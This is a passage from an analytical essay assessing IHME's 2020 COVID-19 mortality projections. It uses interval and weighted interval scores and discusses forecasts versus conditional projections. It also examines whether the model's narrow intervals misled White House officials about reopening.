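
Statisticians call the narrowness of intervals their sharpness. Sharp intervals are useful to a hospital manager only if they are also calibrated, since anyone can produce a narrow interval by ignoring sources of error. The interval score, which Bracher and colleagues recommended for epidemic forecasts, puts the two qualities on one scale. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, the score is:

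- u − l, if y falls inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y), if y falls below it
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u), if y falls above it

Lower scores are better. α is the share of outcomes the interval is supposed to miss, so for a 95% interval α is 0.05 and 2/α is 40. The score is then the width of the interval in deaths, plus 40 points for each death by which the outcome falls outside it.

The penalty of 40 points for each death outside the interval rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster raises her upper limit by one death, she adds one point to her penalty but avoids 40 points if the outcome is higher still. The change improves her expected score only if she thinks the chance of a higher outcome is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. She therefore gets her best expected score by setting the upper limit so that she believes the outcome has a 2.5% chance of exceeding it, and the same reasoning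 applies to the lower limit. A score with this property is called proper. Forecasters can't expect to improve it by making their intervals wider or narrower than they believe they should be.

### The national totals

Deaths exceeded the upper bound of IHME's April interval, 140,381, whichever end date is used. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* gives the April projection of 60,308 deaths as running through the end of July, but IHME's national projections that spring ran to 4 August. Johns Hopkins had already counted 153,268 deaths by the evening of 31 July, according to Rappler (2020).

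The next table compares six releases with the August count and gives their scores. The 13 April interval comes from an IHME statement quoted in The Daily Wire's *Top COVID-19 Model Significantly Lowers U.S. Death Toll Estimate — Again*.

| Release | Point estimate | 95% interval | Days ahead | Contains 156,668? | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 | 131 | Yes | 123,864 |
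| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 | 121 | No | 897,650 |
| 13 April | 68,841 | 30,188 to 175,965 | 113 | Yes | 145,777 |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 | 109 | No | 757,798 |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 | 92 | Yes | 147,798 |
| 10 May | 137,184 | 102,783 to 223,489 | 86 | Yes | 120,706 |

The March interval contained the outcome, so its score is just its width, 162,106 − 38,242 = 123,864. The interval of 17 April was narrower, at 106,318, but the outcome was 16,287 deaths above its upper end. Its score is 106,318 + 40 × 16,287 = 757,798, about six times as bad. The penalty for missing the outcome was more than 650,000 points, while the narrower width reduced the score by only about 17,500.

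Four of the six intervals contained the reported toll. The common criticism that IHME's intervals were far too narrow is therefore well supported for daily deaths in the states but much less so for the national total, where it applies to the releases of 5 and 17 April. Between 13 and 17 April, IHME lowered its point estimate by about 8,500 deaths and the upper end of its interval by about 35,600, and the new interval missed a toll that the earlier one would have contained.

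All six rows share one outcome, so they are weak evidence about calibration, and the March interval contained the toll partly by luck. The count on 4 August was 5,438 below the upper end of the interval, and AFP reported 1,302 new deaths that day. At that rate the toll would have passed the upper end in a little over four days. The March projection had deaths almost stopping in early June, so the closing date should hardly have mattered, but the toll was still rising when the projection ended.

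Reported COVID-19 deaths understate how many people the pandemic killed. HCPLive reported an estimate by Steven Woolf and colleagues of 225,530 deaths above the normal number, of which 150,541 were attributed to COVID-19. Healio's *Deaths spike 20% in U.S. during 4-month period* (2020) gives the period as March to July. Of the six intervals, only that of 4 May reaches 225,530. Reported deaths are still the fair test of IHME's projections, because IHME fitted its model to them and Woolf said that some of the excess came from disruptions to ordinary life and care.

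### State totals in April and May

As with New York in March, a state's total could miss its interval while the national interval held. In *Revisiting COVID-19 Model Predictions from April* (2020), the statistician Sharon Lohr checked IHME's projection for Arizona from 13 April, the same date as one of the successful national intervals. By the end of July, Arizona's total was above the 95% band. Lohr did not blame the symmetry of the bell curve, because Arizona had not yet passed its peak and so had not reached the falling half. The model had put the peak at about 1 May, nearly three months too early. It assumed that the state would keep its distancing measures through May and then follow the pattern of places that had done the same, but Arizona let restaurants reopen on 11 May.

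The May model did better on state totals than its next-day record would suggest. On 10 May, IHME published ranges for seven states through 4 August, which can be compared with the tally in *Cases in the U.S* (2020) from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| State | Point estimate, 10 May | 95% interval | Deaths by 4 August | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31,620 | 30,105 to 33,954 | 32,429 | Yes |
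| New Jersey | 14,752 | 12,255 to 19,594 | 15,857 | Yes |
| Michigan | 6,217 | 5,394 to 8,036 | 6,471 | Yes |
| California | 6,086 | 4,187 to 9,855 | 9,501 | Yes |
| Florida | 5,440 | 3,027 to 11,592 | 7,402 | Yes |
| Georgia | 3,596 | 2,139 to 7,078 | 3,921 | Yes |
| Texas | 2,567 | 1,513 to 5,487 | 7,261 | No |

Six out of seven is close to what a calibrated forecaster would achieve, but the sample is small and IHME picked the states for a press release. In New York and New Jersey, most of the deaths had already happened by 10 May, so little was left to predict. The New York result also depends on counting probable deaths. The CDC's figure includes 4,626 of them from New York City, and without them the total would be 27,803, below the bottom of the range.

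The death toll was higher than the point estimate in all seven states. If the states were independent, an unbiased forecast would be too low in all seven about once in 128 times, but they were not independent. Most likely the model underestimated the summer's spread, and this one error made all seven estimates too low. The intervals were still wide enough to include the actual toll in every state except Texas.

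In Texas, as in the national forecasts of 5 and 17 April, IHME missed the outcome after lowering an upper limit that would have been high enough. Its 4 May range for the state was 1,470 to 10,721 deaths, which would have contained the outcome, but six days later it cut the upper end almost in half. In each case, IHME relied too heavily on a few days of new data to forecast deaths through the summer.

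### What the interval score leaves out

The interval score ignores the point estimate, so the releases of 26 March and 10 May get almost the same score, even though their point estimates were about 75,600 and 19,500 deaths too low, respectively. Evaluators therefore tend to use the weighted interval score, which combines the error of the median forecast with the scores of several intervals at different levels. It has become the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, according to *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on predicting disease from wastewater.

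With only one 95% interval, and with IHME's point estimate standing in for the median m, the formula in Bracher and colleagues becomes:

WIS = (½ × |y − m| + 0.025 × interval score) / 1.5

The 10 May release scores about 8,500, the 26 March release about 27,200 and the 17 April release about 44,700, where lower is better. On this measure the May projection was clearly the best of the three, and the March projection still did better than the April one that replaced it. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many American teams, asked for eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%, so that a team could not do well by getting a single range right.

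Scoring rules differ in which errors they penalise most. Bracher and colleagues give the example of two forecasts of a count such as hospital beds, one centred on 60 and the other on 80 with a somewhat narrower spread. The outcome is 190, far above both. The first forecast gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, because its wider spread left slightly more room for an extreme. The second gets the better weighted interval score because it was closer to the outcome. A hospital that prepared for the upper end of the second forecast would have had 128 beds ready, compared with 118 for the first, so the second was arguably more useful for planning. But if a single badly misguided forecast would do great harm, the logarithmic score may be the better choice because it penalises such misses more heavily.

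### IHME's comparison of international models

Members of IHME's forecasting team later published a broader comparison, *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021). They screened 386 models and kept seven that covered several countries, forecast at least four weeks ahead and had a public archive of dated forecasts. They measured the gap between projected and reported total deaths as a percentage of the reported total, and took the median over many places.

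For forecasts from October 2020, IHME's median error was 9.4% at six weeks and 24.6% at twelve. A model from the University of Southern California had slightly lower errors, 6.9% and 23.7%. The worst model at twelve weeks, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had an error of 36.4%. In the most recent forecasts available for each horizon, IHME had the lowest twelve-week error, 23.6%. Peak timing was harder to predict. Six weeks ahead, the models' median error was 20 days, and they tended to put peaks too early.

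The researchers had an obvious interest in the result, but they disclosed it, released their data and code, and ranked a competitor first in October. Their choice of measure matters more than their affiliation. Median absolute error measures the accuracy of point estimates, not whether the intervals were wide enough. It is also unaffected by how badly the worst half of the forecasts missed, and intervals are supposed to cover those cases.

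Measuring error on total deaths makes every model look more accurate, because the total includes people who had died before the forecast. IHME's projection of 4 May was about 14% below the eventual toll, but some 68,000 people had already died by then. For the deaths still to come, the projection was about 25% too low. The team had a sound reason for using totals, which are less sensitive than daily counts to late reports. They also published results for weekly deaths in a supplement.

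By October, IHME was running a different model. The good results in Friedman and colleagues' main comparison are for the version with splines, which IHME had adopted at the end of May. They are evidence that the institute learned to forecast deaths about as well as anyone, but they do not change the findings about the March intervals.

Researchers could test IHME this closely because it had kept its old forecasts publicly available. The vast majority of the 386 models did not qualify for the comparison because their makers had not published dated forecasts, which are needed to calculate the coverage of their intervals.

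## Forecast or conditional projection?

Testing IHME's intervals against the deaths that followed is fair only if IHME was trying to predict those deaths. Schroeder argues that its national projection applied only if the country kept to strict distancing, so it was not meant to predict the actual national toll.

### A hospital's question and a governor's

A forecast is an unconditional statement about what will happen, while a conditional projection describes what would happen if given assumptions held, whether or not anyone expects them to. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) point out that both involve assumptions. Anyone who forecasts July's deaths must assume something about how people will behave in June. A forecaster who is unsure about that behaviour widens the forecast's range to cover the possibilities. A modeller who makes a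 conditional projection assumes a particular behaviour and usually does not say how likely it is.

A hospital administrator buying ventilators needs a forecast, because patients will arrive whether or not the governor acts as a modeller assumed. A governor deciding whether to close schools needs a conditional projection for each option. A forecast is of little use to her, because the forecaster has already had to guess what she will decide. If the forecaster expects her to close the schools, the forecast will be low, and she may conclude from it that she can leave them open.

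The governor therefore decides whether to issue the order, while the hospital has to treat it as uncertain. Runge and colleagues make the same point about vaccine recommendations, which the CDC controls but a hospital can't know in advance.

In early 2020, officials in Hawaii faced the same kind of question as the hospital. According to *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling*, they were considering whether to refit hotel rooms or a convention centre for patients, and either plan would have required the US Army Corps of Engineers and a lot of money. They had few or no epidemiologists to advise them and no other tool, so they turned to IHME's website to find out when a surge would come. They needed to know how many patients to expect, including if Hawaii relaxed restrictions too early.

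Modellers use "forecast" and "projection" inconsistently. In *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London warns that people often call both projections and scenarios "forecasts". In his usage, a projection assumes that current conditions continue and a scenario assumes that they change. A 2026 study of chickenpox in Nanjing, *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting*, reserves "forecast" for predictions that the researchers could check against data they had held back. IHME used both words for the same numbers. Its release of 26 March 2020 had "forecasts" in the headline and "Assuming Strong Social Distancing" in the line below.

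### Schroeder's argument

Schroeder was a visiting fellow at IHME for several months in 2010 and has since co-edited and co-authored work with Murray, its director. He discloses these ties and says he had not spoken to anyone at the institute since the pandemic began. His evidence comes from published documents and statements, so readers can check it.

He defends the version of early April, when the point estimate was about 60,000 deaths. His argument has four premises:

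1. IHME stated the condition in the heading of its website, which read "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". Its list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) defined full distancing as strict stay-at-home orders, closed schools, closed non-essential businesses and severe limits on travel.
2. IHME posed a conditional question in its March paper. It asked how many people would die "assuming social distancing measures are maintained".
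3. The condition was plainly unlikely to hold. Many state and federal officials were reluctant to impose strict measures, and IHME did not argue that they would. A forecaster would have had to argue it, because the accuracy of the forecast depended on it.
4. If the condition of a projection fails, later events cannot refute the projection.

Schroeder compares the model to a set of economic projections titled "Assuming Trump Wins Re-election". Once polls suggested that Trump would lose, no sensible reader would treat those figures as a forecast, whatever the economists believed. Schroeder's claim is therefore about how best to read what IHME published, and it could be true even if IHME's staff thought they were forecasting.

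On his reading, the figure can also be used to estimate the effect of failing to distance strictly. About 107,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the end of May, 47,000 more than the figure. If the model was accurate, that failure had caused 47,000 deaths by then.

The first two premises are matters of record, and the fourth is sound. The third is only partly right. In March, IHME's researchers explained that they expected the missing orders within a week because nearly every state was adopting such measures quickly. That was reasonable at the time. They gave no comparable reason for expecting every state to keep its orders in place until the epidemic was over, and that was the less likely half of the assumption.

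### How IHME described its own figures

Schroeder also reports evidence against his own reading. In its FAQ, IHME used the language of forecasting and said it had built the model to help hospitals prepare for patients in the coming weeks. When critics attacked the projections, Murray replied, "We were willing to make a forecast." He pointed to results that had proved accurate and expressed surprise that most states had not adopted the measures assumed in the model, so he had presumably expected that condition to hold.

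IHME's April paper, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, is even harder to reconcile with Schroeder's view. It opens by saying that hospital planners need "forecasts of the most likely trajectory" and will want to plan for the higher values in the range. That advice makes sense only if the range covers what may actually happen. Near the end, however, the paper restricts its results to "a scenario of continued implementation of social distancing mandates" and leaves out any resurgence.

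In IHME's favour, Murray attached the warning about relaxing to the first release. A July 2020 news report quoted by Digby's Blog (2020) adds that the modellers spoke to Birx or her team almost daily. They said they had often cautioned that the work was a snapshot based on key assumptions, such as people continuing to distance until 1 June. By July the modellers had a motive to remember it this way, but the March release supports their account.

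On 17 April, however, IHME announced that Vermont, West Virginia, Montana and Hawaii might be able to relax some measures from 4 May, provided they had "robust containment strategies". IHME was using the model to judge when states could relax measures. Even Schroeder, who defends the model, holds that it could not show whether to do so, since it covered only one scenario, in which nobody relaxed them. The model could not represent containment either.

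The model's origins may explain why it mixed forecast and conditional projection. IHME first built it for hospitals in the Seattle area, which adopted strict distancing early. For those hospitals, Schroeder notes, a projection that assumed strict distancing may have been equivalent to a forecast. The two were no longer equivalent once IHME applied the same method to states whose governors were less willing to impose such measures.

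### Misses that the assumption cannot excuse

Researchers find conditional projections harder to judge than forecasts, which is why *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers only forecasts. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, does judge projections. It assesses separately whether a scenario's assumptions held and how well calibrated the models were. IHME's projections can be evaluated in the same way, by looking at days and places where a broken assumption could not have made much difference.

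A conditional projection and a forecast are most clearly the same thing for the next day's deaths, because no governor could change that count by lifting an order. People who died on a given day had caught the virus weeks earlier, and most were already in hospital the day before. IHME put the average time from admission to death at eight days, and in April it used hospital admissions to predict deaths over the following eight days. Someone who died on 31 March had typically entered hospital around 23 March, before IHME published anything.

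IHME's March intervals nevertheless missed the next day's deaths in at least half of the states. Late and irregular reporting explains some of those misses. Defiance of stay-at-home orders doesn't explain any of them, and it would in any case have raised deaths, while many of the counts were below the interval. The projections of intensive-care use in New York on 1 April, which Chin and colleagues checked, were also too high. Ioannidis (2020) similarly concludes that even epidemic models built directly on data failed to predict next-day deaths, although the long-term unpredictability of epidemics doesn't affect forecasts that short.

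This means that the March intervals were too narrow for reasons unrelated to distancing. It does not refute Schroeder, who defends only the projected total in the April version, which had better next-day intervals.

The death toll passed 60,000 before the end of April, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*. The version of the model that Schroeder defends assumed that states would adopt any missing measures within seven days, by the middle of April. If death follows infection by about three weeks, a state that missed this deadline would have added few deaths before early May. By 4 May more than 68,000 people had died, or more than 63,000 without New York City's roughly 4,600 probable deaths. The country had thus exceeded the point estimate for the whole wave before most of the effects of late orders or early reopening could appear. The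 toll was still far below the upper end of the interval, which was 140,381 in the release of 17 April.

New York is a better test of the projection than the country as a whole, because a defender could argue that much of the country never had the kind of lockdown IHME assumed. In March, New York closed schools and non-essential businesses and told people to stay at home, which was enough under IHME's own rule, and New York City did not begin to reopen until June. Yet the toll that Findl and Suárez give for the state by 22 June was above the top of IHME's March range. If that count includes the city's probable deaths, confirmed deaths alone were close to the top of the range, so the range may have missed only narrowly. The point estimate was still less than half the toll.

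Findl and Suárez attribute such errors to the model's symmetrical curve. Where epidemics had peaked, deaths declined more slowly than the model allowed. In Johns Hopkins' *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, reviewers also listed slow decreases in deaths, along with resurgences, among the things IHME's approach had difficulty capturing. A resurgence may result from a broken lockdown, but deaths can decrease slowly even while a lockdown is in force. Italy had been under a national lockdown for a month by 10 April. IHME's charts showed deaths there falling to 335 that day and 281 the next, but Italy reported 570 and 619.

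If the August toll cannot count against IHME's projections because their condition failed, as Schroeder argues, it cannot count in their favour either. The national interval of 26 March contained the toll, but this is not evidence that the projection was accurate, because it was conditional on a scenario that did not occur.

### The figure as a lower bound

On 11 April 2020, the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite criticism of the model. He wrote that people were treating 60,000 deaths as a real prediction and using it to plan the reopening of the economy and to refuse medical equipment to states. At the time, IHME's website showed 61,545 deaths, with fewer than 100 a day by the end of May and none from 20 June.

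IHME projected New York's last death for 20 May. Mowshowitz reasoned that, because deaths follow infections by about three weeks, the projection required almost nobody in the state to catch the virus after the end of April. But the subway was still running. The authorities in Wuhan had blockaded apartment buildings and taken suspected cases away, and they still kept severe restrictions long after the stage at which IHME projected that American deaths would reach zero. He concluded that IHME had calculated the best possible outcome, so its central estimate was really a lower bound. He rejected the published interval and said he would like to bet against it.

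He was wrong about one detail. IHME counted a day with three or four measures as zero, and he took this to mean that nobody under such measures would be infected outside the home. In the March paper, the count helped determine when the peak came and, in one variant of the model, the final death rate, but it did not set infections to zero. Projected deaths still fell to zero because of the bell curve, so his description of the results was accurate.

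He also left his readers an exercise, which was to work out the reproduction number that the projection implied. This is the average number of people whom each infected person infects, usually written R. If restrictions stay the same and few people are immune, R stays roughly constant, and when it is below 1 deaths fall by a constant percentage each day. Suppose that five days pass between one infection and the next. The time for daily deaths to fall from 2,300, IHME's March figure for the peak, to 10 is then:

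days = 5 × ln(2,300/10) / (−ln R)

This takes about 39 days with R at 0.5, 122 days at 0.8, and about 258 days at 0.9. In the single-curve version of the March projection it took 46 days, which corresponds to an average R of about 0.55. A country could keep every order in force, have an R of 0.8, and still have deaths from the virus in August. "Full social distancing" therefore did not determine when the wave would end, and a one-week interval for that date was too narrow even as a conditional projection.

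IHME's critic Mowshowitz and its defender Schroeder largely agree on what the 60,000 figure meant. Schroeder calls it a best-case projection and writes that the public should have taken a "much darker and more urgent message" from it. Both thought full compliance was unlikely and objected to officials who treated the number as the expected toll. They disagree about who was to blame. Mowshowitz blamed the modellers as well as the people who relied on them. Schroeder thinks IHME could have explained its model better, but that policymakers and journalists should have noticed a condition printed in the heading.

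They also disagree about whether 60,000 deaths was credible for a country that did comply. Schroeder points to Germany, which had about a quarter of the US population and 9,000 deaths in its first wave. That is equivalent to about 36,000 American deaths, so 60,000 was possible. France, however, went into lockdown in mid-March, and IHME's April paper already put French deaths at 18,485, equivalent to about 91,000 in a country the size of the United States. The death toll under strict distancing depends heavily on how far the virus has spread before distancing begins.

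### How a condition narrows an interval

Schroeder mentions IHME's "very large" uncertainty estimates in a footnote and sets them aside. But his reading helps explain how an interval can be very wide and still too narrow for the person using it.

Suppose there are only two ways the country might behave. The following numbers are invented, with deaths in thousands:

| Behaviour | Probability | Mean deaths | Standard deviation |
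|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0.3 | 60 | 20 |
| Partial compliance | 0.7 | 150 | 40 |

A governor who can choose between the two needs to see the separate rows, which imply that full compliance would save about 90,000 lives. A hospital system that can't choose needs one forecast that combines them, with a mean of 0.3 × 60,000 + 0.7 × 150,000 = 123,000 deaths.

The law of total variance gives its spread. If D is the number of deaths and C is the country's behaviour, then:

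Var(D) = E[Var(D | C)] + Var(E[D | C])

The first term is the average variance within the two cases, or how uncertain deaths would remain if we knew how people would behave:

0.3 × 20² + 0.7 × 40² = 1,240

The other term is the variance between the cases, which comes from not knowing which of them will occur:

0.3 × (60 − 123)² + 0.7 × (150 − 123)² = 1,701

The total variance is 2,941, so the standard deviation is about 54. A modeller who assumes full compliance reports a standard deviation of 20, because that assumption leaves out most of the variance (1,701 of the total) as well as the higher variance of the partial-compliance case.

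If deaths in each case follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval under full compliance runs from about 21,000 to 99,000, and the unconditional interval runs from about 32,000 to 222,000. The first interval is perfectly calibrated for a country that complies fully. But even if the model is correct, the chance that this interval will contain the actual toll is only about 36%. Full compliance contributes 0.3 × 0.95 to that figure, and partial compliance contributes 0.7 × 0.10 because its lowest tolls also fall inside the interval. Even if full compliance had a probability of 0.9, the chance would be about 87%.

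The same thing happens in projections of real outbreaks. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, a 2026 paper, projects how many cases of Bundibugyo virus disease, a relative of Ebola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo would have recorded by 14 January 2027. If growth levels off along a logistic curve, the total is 2,435, with a 95% range of 2,182 to 2,722. If growth slows along a different S-shaped curve, the Gompertz, the total is 3,508, and its range of 3,049 to 4,110 does not overlap the first. If cases keep rising at the recent pace, the total is 10,839. Someone who saw only the logistic projection would think the total was known to within about 12%. The paper presents all three and describes them as "conditional planning scenarios rather than calibrated predictions".

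According to Runge and colleagues, such projections amount to a forecast only if the scenarios together represent the full uncertainty about the factors that matter and each has a probability, which the modeller can update as evidence arrives. For IHME in April 2020, that would have meant publishing a probability that governors would keep their orders in force and that people would obey them. Epidemiologists have no special skill at predicting political decisions, so their reluctance to try is understandable. But a hospital manager who receives only the conditional figure still has to judge how likely the condition is. If she takes the interval at face value, she is in effect treating the condition as certain.

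## Did the projections mislead policymakers?

People who say that IHME misled policymakers are usually making three claims at once:

- Officials relied on the model.
- Its narrow intervals gave them false confidence.
- With better intervals, they would have made different decisions.

Evidence that officials relied heavily on the IHME model would not by itself show that its narrow intervals misled them. They could have gone wrong for another reason, such as quoting the central number without its range or forgetting that the model assumed strict distancing. Wider intervals would not necessarily have corrected either mistake.

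### The decision to keep restrictions in place

In late March 2020, President Donald Trump hoped to reopen the country by Easter, 12 April. On 29 March he gave up that date and extended the federal distancing guidelines to 30 April. At that day's briefing, Birx said her team had reviewed 12 models and then built its own from reported cases (White House, 2020). She said IHME had been working in parallel without her team's knowledge and "ended up at the same numbers". By her account, IHME confirmed an estimate that the White House already had.

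On 31 March the White House projected 100,000 to 240,000 deaths even with distancing. IHME's March point estimate, about 81,000, was below that range. White House officials refused to explain how they had arrived at their projection, according to *Experts, Trump's advisers doubt White House's 240,000 coronavirus deaths estimate*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, said the task force had given his group about a day to answer its questions.

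Officials also did not say what period the range covered. IHME's figures stopped in August, while Imperial College's worst case covered a couple of years. Without an end date, nobody can judge whether the range was accurate. The death toll on 4 August was within the range, but at that day's pace it would have passed 240,000 about nine weeks later.

At the White House briefing on 31 March, Birx credited teams at Harvard, Columbia, Northeastern and Imperial with showing how far distancing could reduce deaths (White House, 2020). She said the University of Washington model gave "the most detail of the time course", but stated publicly that it "assumes full mitigation". She was less clear about whether the official range made the same assumption. At first she said it did not assume that every American would follow every guideline. Later, when a reporter asked for the low end under full mitigation,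 Trump repeated the range and Birx added, "That was full mitigation."

These projections influenced policy. Officials told the Post that the range of 100,000 to 240,000 had convinced Trump to extend the guidelines. Anthony Fauci, the director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said on 29 March that the possibility of so many cases had "played a role in our decision". Axios' *White House projects 100,000 to 240,000 U.S. coronavirus deaths* (2020) reported that Trump had also seen "bleak hospital images", including scenes from Elmhurst Hospital, near where he grew up in Queens. IHME's model was one of several influences, and at this stage its projections supported caution.

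The effect reached some states too. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had resisted a stay-at-home order, but a reporter on CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2020) said DeSantis issued one because of the president's grave tone at a briefing. Trump also used the projected peak to explain why the federal government was keeping almost 10,000 ventilators in reserve. He told reporters, "You see the chart. We haven't hit the top yet." Deciding when and where to send ventilators was close to IHME's original purpose for the model.

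### How 60,000 became a sign of success

In early April IHME cut its projection of US deaths from nearly 84,000 to about 60,400, according to Live Science's *Why a highly-cited coronavirus model now projects thousands fewer US deaths*. On 8 April Trump cited the falling projections and said he wanted to "open with a big bang", probably soon, Good Morning America reported. Two days later he said the toll was heading "substantially below the 100,000", a figure he called "the low end", according to the White House transcript.

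He was comparing IHME's new figure with the White House's old range. IHME's own estimate had fallen by 28%, but the new figure was 40% below the bottom of the White House range and 75% below the top. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from switching models.

Officials had already begun to treat the range as a target. On 29 March Trump said that if the country held deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000, "we all, together, have done a very good job". Fauci said he wanted to push the number down instead of concentrating on "the upper and the lower", which made sense for a health official asking people to stay at home. But once the range was a target, a lower projection looked like an achievement, even if it came from a different model.

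The lower projection of 60,000 deaths also depended on restrictions that the White House was preparing to lift. IHME's new version still assumed that schools and businesses would stay closed until August, according to WRAL's *Birx says drop in US death projection is due to Americans changing*, but the federal guidelines were due to expire on 30 April. A news report republished by Brewminate had described a similar mismatch around 1 April, when IHME was assuming restrictions until 1 June.

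On 14 April Birx and Fauci gave Trump a plan for reopening. On 16 April he published it and told governors, "You're going to call your own shots." Two days later he said there were positive signs that the virus had "passed its peak", according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks at a White House Coronavirus Task Force Press Briefing* (2020).

Epidemiologists objected at once. In a report from the health news site STAT, published by KQED as *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, Ruth Etzioni of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center called the use of the projections for policy "a travesty unfolding before our eyes". She worried that people would take the fall in the projections as proof that the government's response had averted a catastrophe, when the early figures had been shaky. Like the president, the journalists confused IHME's figures with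 the White House's. They wrote that IHME had initially projected up to 240,000 deaths, but that was the top of the White House range, and IHME's upper limit in March was about 162,000.

On 24 April Politico reported that Trump had "latched onto" the 60,000 figure, according to KFF Health News' *Administration Latched Onto Model That Predicted Far Rosier Outbreak Outcome* (2020). In a longer excerpt from Politico in Hot Air's *How overly optimistic modeling distorted Trump team’s coronavirus response* (2020), public health experts make the main causal claim, that the sudden drop in IHME's numbers had given the administration, governors and some health professionals the confidence to talk about reopening by summer. This is informed opinion, but the experts were judging other people's motives in retrospect.

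Superville (2020) wrote for the Associated Press that the reported death toll passed 60,000 on 29 April. On 1 May Trump said he hoped it would stay below 100,000, and on 3 May he suggested a toll of 80,000 to 90,000. The next day IHME raised its projection to more than 134,000.

Other critics thought models in general were too gloomy. The Hill's *Models under scrutiny as coronavirus gets more politicized* describes conservatives who said models had exaggerated the threat and wrecked the economy, and people on the left who said the administration was choosing hopelessly optimistic ones.

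### What IHME told the White House

In The New York Times' *Inside Trump's Failure* (2020), which drew on interviews with more than two dozen officials, Murray said IHME had "made clear" to the White House that transmission would fall to almost nothing only if the mandates stayed in place. He recalled that "the tone shifted" around April 22, when officials began asking what would happen if states lifted them.

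The reopening guidelines were already six days old by 22 April, so if Murray remembered the date correctly, officials wrote them without first asking IHME how many more people might die if states reopened. IHME could not yet have given them a good answer. Murray had said around 1 April that his team was working on a projection of the rebound, but the institute did not release a model that could represent one until 4 May. Even without such a model, Fauci warned of a rebound at the 22 April briefing, as MPR News' *Trump didn't see it coming* (2020) reported.

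Murray was defending his institute when he spoke to the Times, but the transcript of 31 March supports his main point, since Birx had told the country what the model assumed. Schroeder's charge that the White House misused a conditional result therefore has some force. However, IHME encouraged officials to use its work for decisions about reopening. Theo Vos, a professor there, told Quartz that the team was "very much in the policy sphere" of when it would be prudent to relax measures, and that it was lucky the White House had listened to it. He also warned in the article that deaths might decline more slowly than the curve predicted.

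A task force official told the Times that Birx had used the model only in a limited way and that the White House relied on "real data, not modeled data". That is hard to reconcile with the briefing at which she presented IHME's curve and praised its detail. The Times reported that the model was among those she relied on most. On 9 April Colorado's health department asked the administration not to use the model to allocate supplies, because conditions in the state were worse than it predicted. Birx replied that these decisions depended on factors beyond that one model, but she did not deny that it was one of them.

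There is therefore good evidence that officials relied on IHME to understand the epidemic and to decide what to tell the public. The evidence that they relied on it for the reopening rules is weaker. Under the guidelines, states were to wait for a fall in cases, or at least in the share of tests that came back positive. A governor who followed them would have based the decision on recent test results, regardless of what IHME projected for August.

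### Did the intervals give officials false confidence?

The narrow intervals could have misled only an official who took the upper end as a realistic worst case and relaxed because it seemed tolerable. Trump's public statements suggest that he paid little attention to the upper end. He said on 10 April that deaths would be well below 100,000, but IHME's interval went up to 136,401 on 5 April and to 175,965 on 13 April. On 3 May he estimated 80,000 to 90,000 deaths, when the upper end was about 131,000.

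The intervals may have been too narrow, but they were still wide enough to contradict what the president was saying. Vos defended the April revisions as "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted". The cut to 60,000 was inside the earlier range, so a reader who had been using the whole range, not only the middle number, would have had little reason to celebrate.

Several senior officials distrusted the projections. "You can't really rely upon models," Fauci told a task force meeting in the week of the 31 March briefing, according to the Post. Robert Redfield, the director of the CDC, also had doubts. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, compared IHME's forecasts with what had happened three weeks later and found their accuracy inconsistent. This was a rough version of the test Marchant and colleagues ran, so at least one person in the White House had direct evidence that the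 model was unreliable. The White House also had its own range, with a higher upper end than IHME's. Birx was still citing it on 3 May, when she said on television that "our projections have always been between 100,000 and 240,000", according to The Week's *Trump's rosy COVID-19 predictions*.

Birx seems to have misjudged the direction of the model's likely error more than its size. On 31 March she said that data from New York, New Jersey and Connecticut weighed heavily in the model and could "skew to a higher peak and more significant mortality". Michigan Public (2020) reported that she hoped those states would prove unusual and pointed to Washington and California, which had avoided a similar surge. The hope was reasonable, but it led her to expect fewer deaths than the model projected. Natalie Dean, a biostatistician at the University of Florida, told the Post that the model was "inherently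 optimistic" because it assumed every state would respond as swiftly as China.

The narrow intervals could have done more harm by making the projected end of the wave look too certain. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, held a meeting every morning where aides discussed how much longer the lockdown should last, and one of their main questions was whether the virus had peaked. IHME's charts showed deaths falling quickly after the peak, with little allowance for a long plateau. An official who believed those charts would have thought May was a fairly safe time to reopen.

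But Birx did not at first expect a quick decline, and IHME was not her only reason for later expecting one. On 31 March she said that deaths would fall more slowly than they had risen, which the model's symmetrical curve did not allow. Later in April she told colleagues that the country was on the same path as Italy, where cases had fallen steadily, and that "we've hit our peak". The Times describes her walking the halls with charts of declining outbreaks. Like IHME, she projected the American epidemic from places where people had complied more closely with restrictions, and she could have made this error without seeing IHME's intervals. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the narrow intervals themselves misled officials about the end of the wave, and the evidence suggests that they did not mislead them about the total death toll.

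### Would better intervals have delayed reopening?

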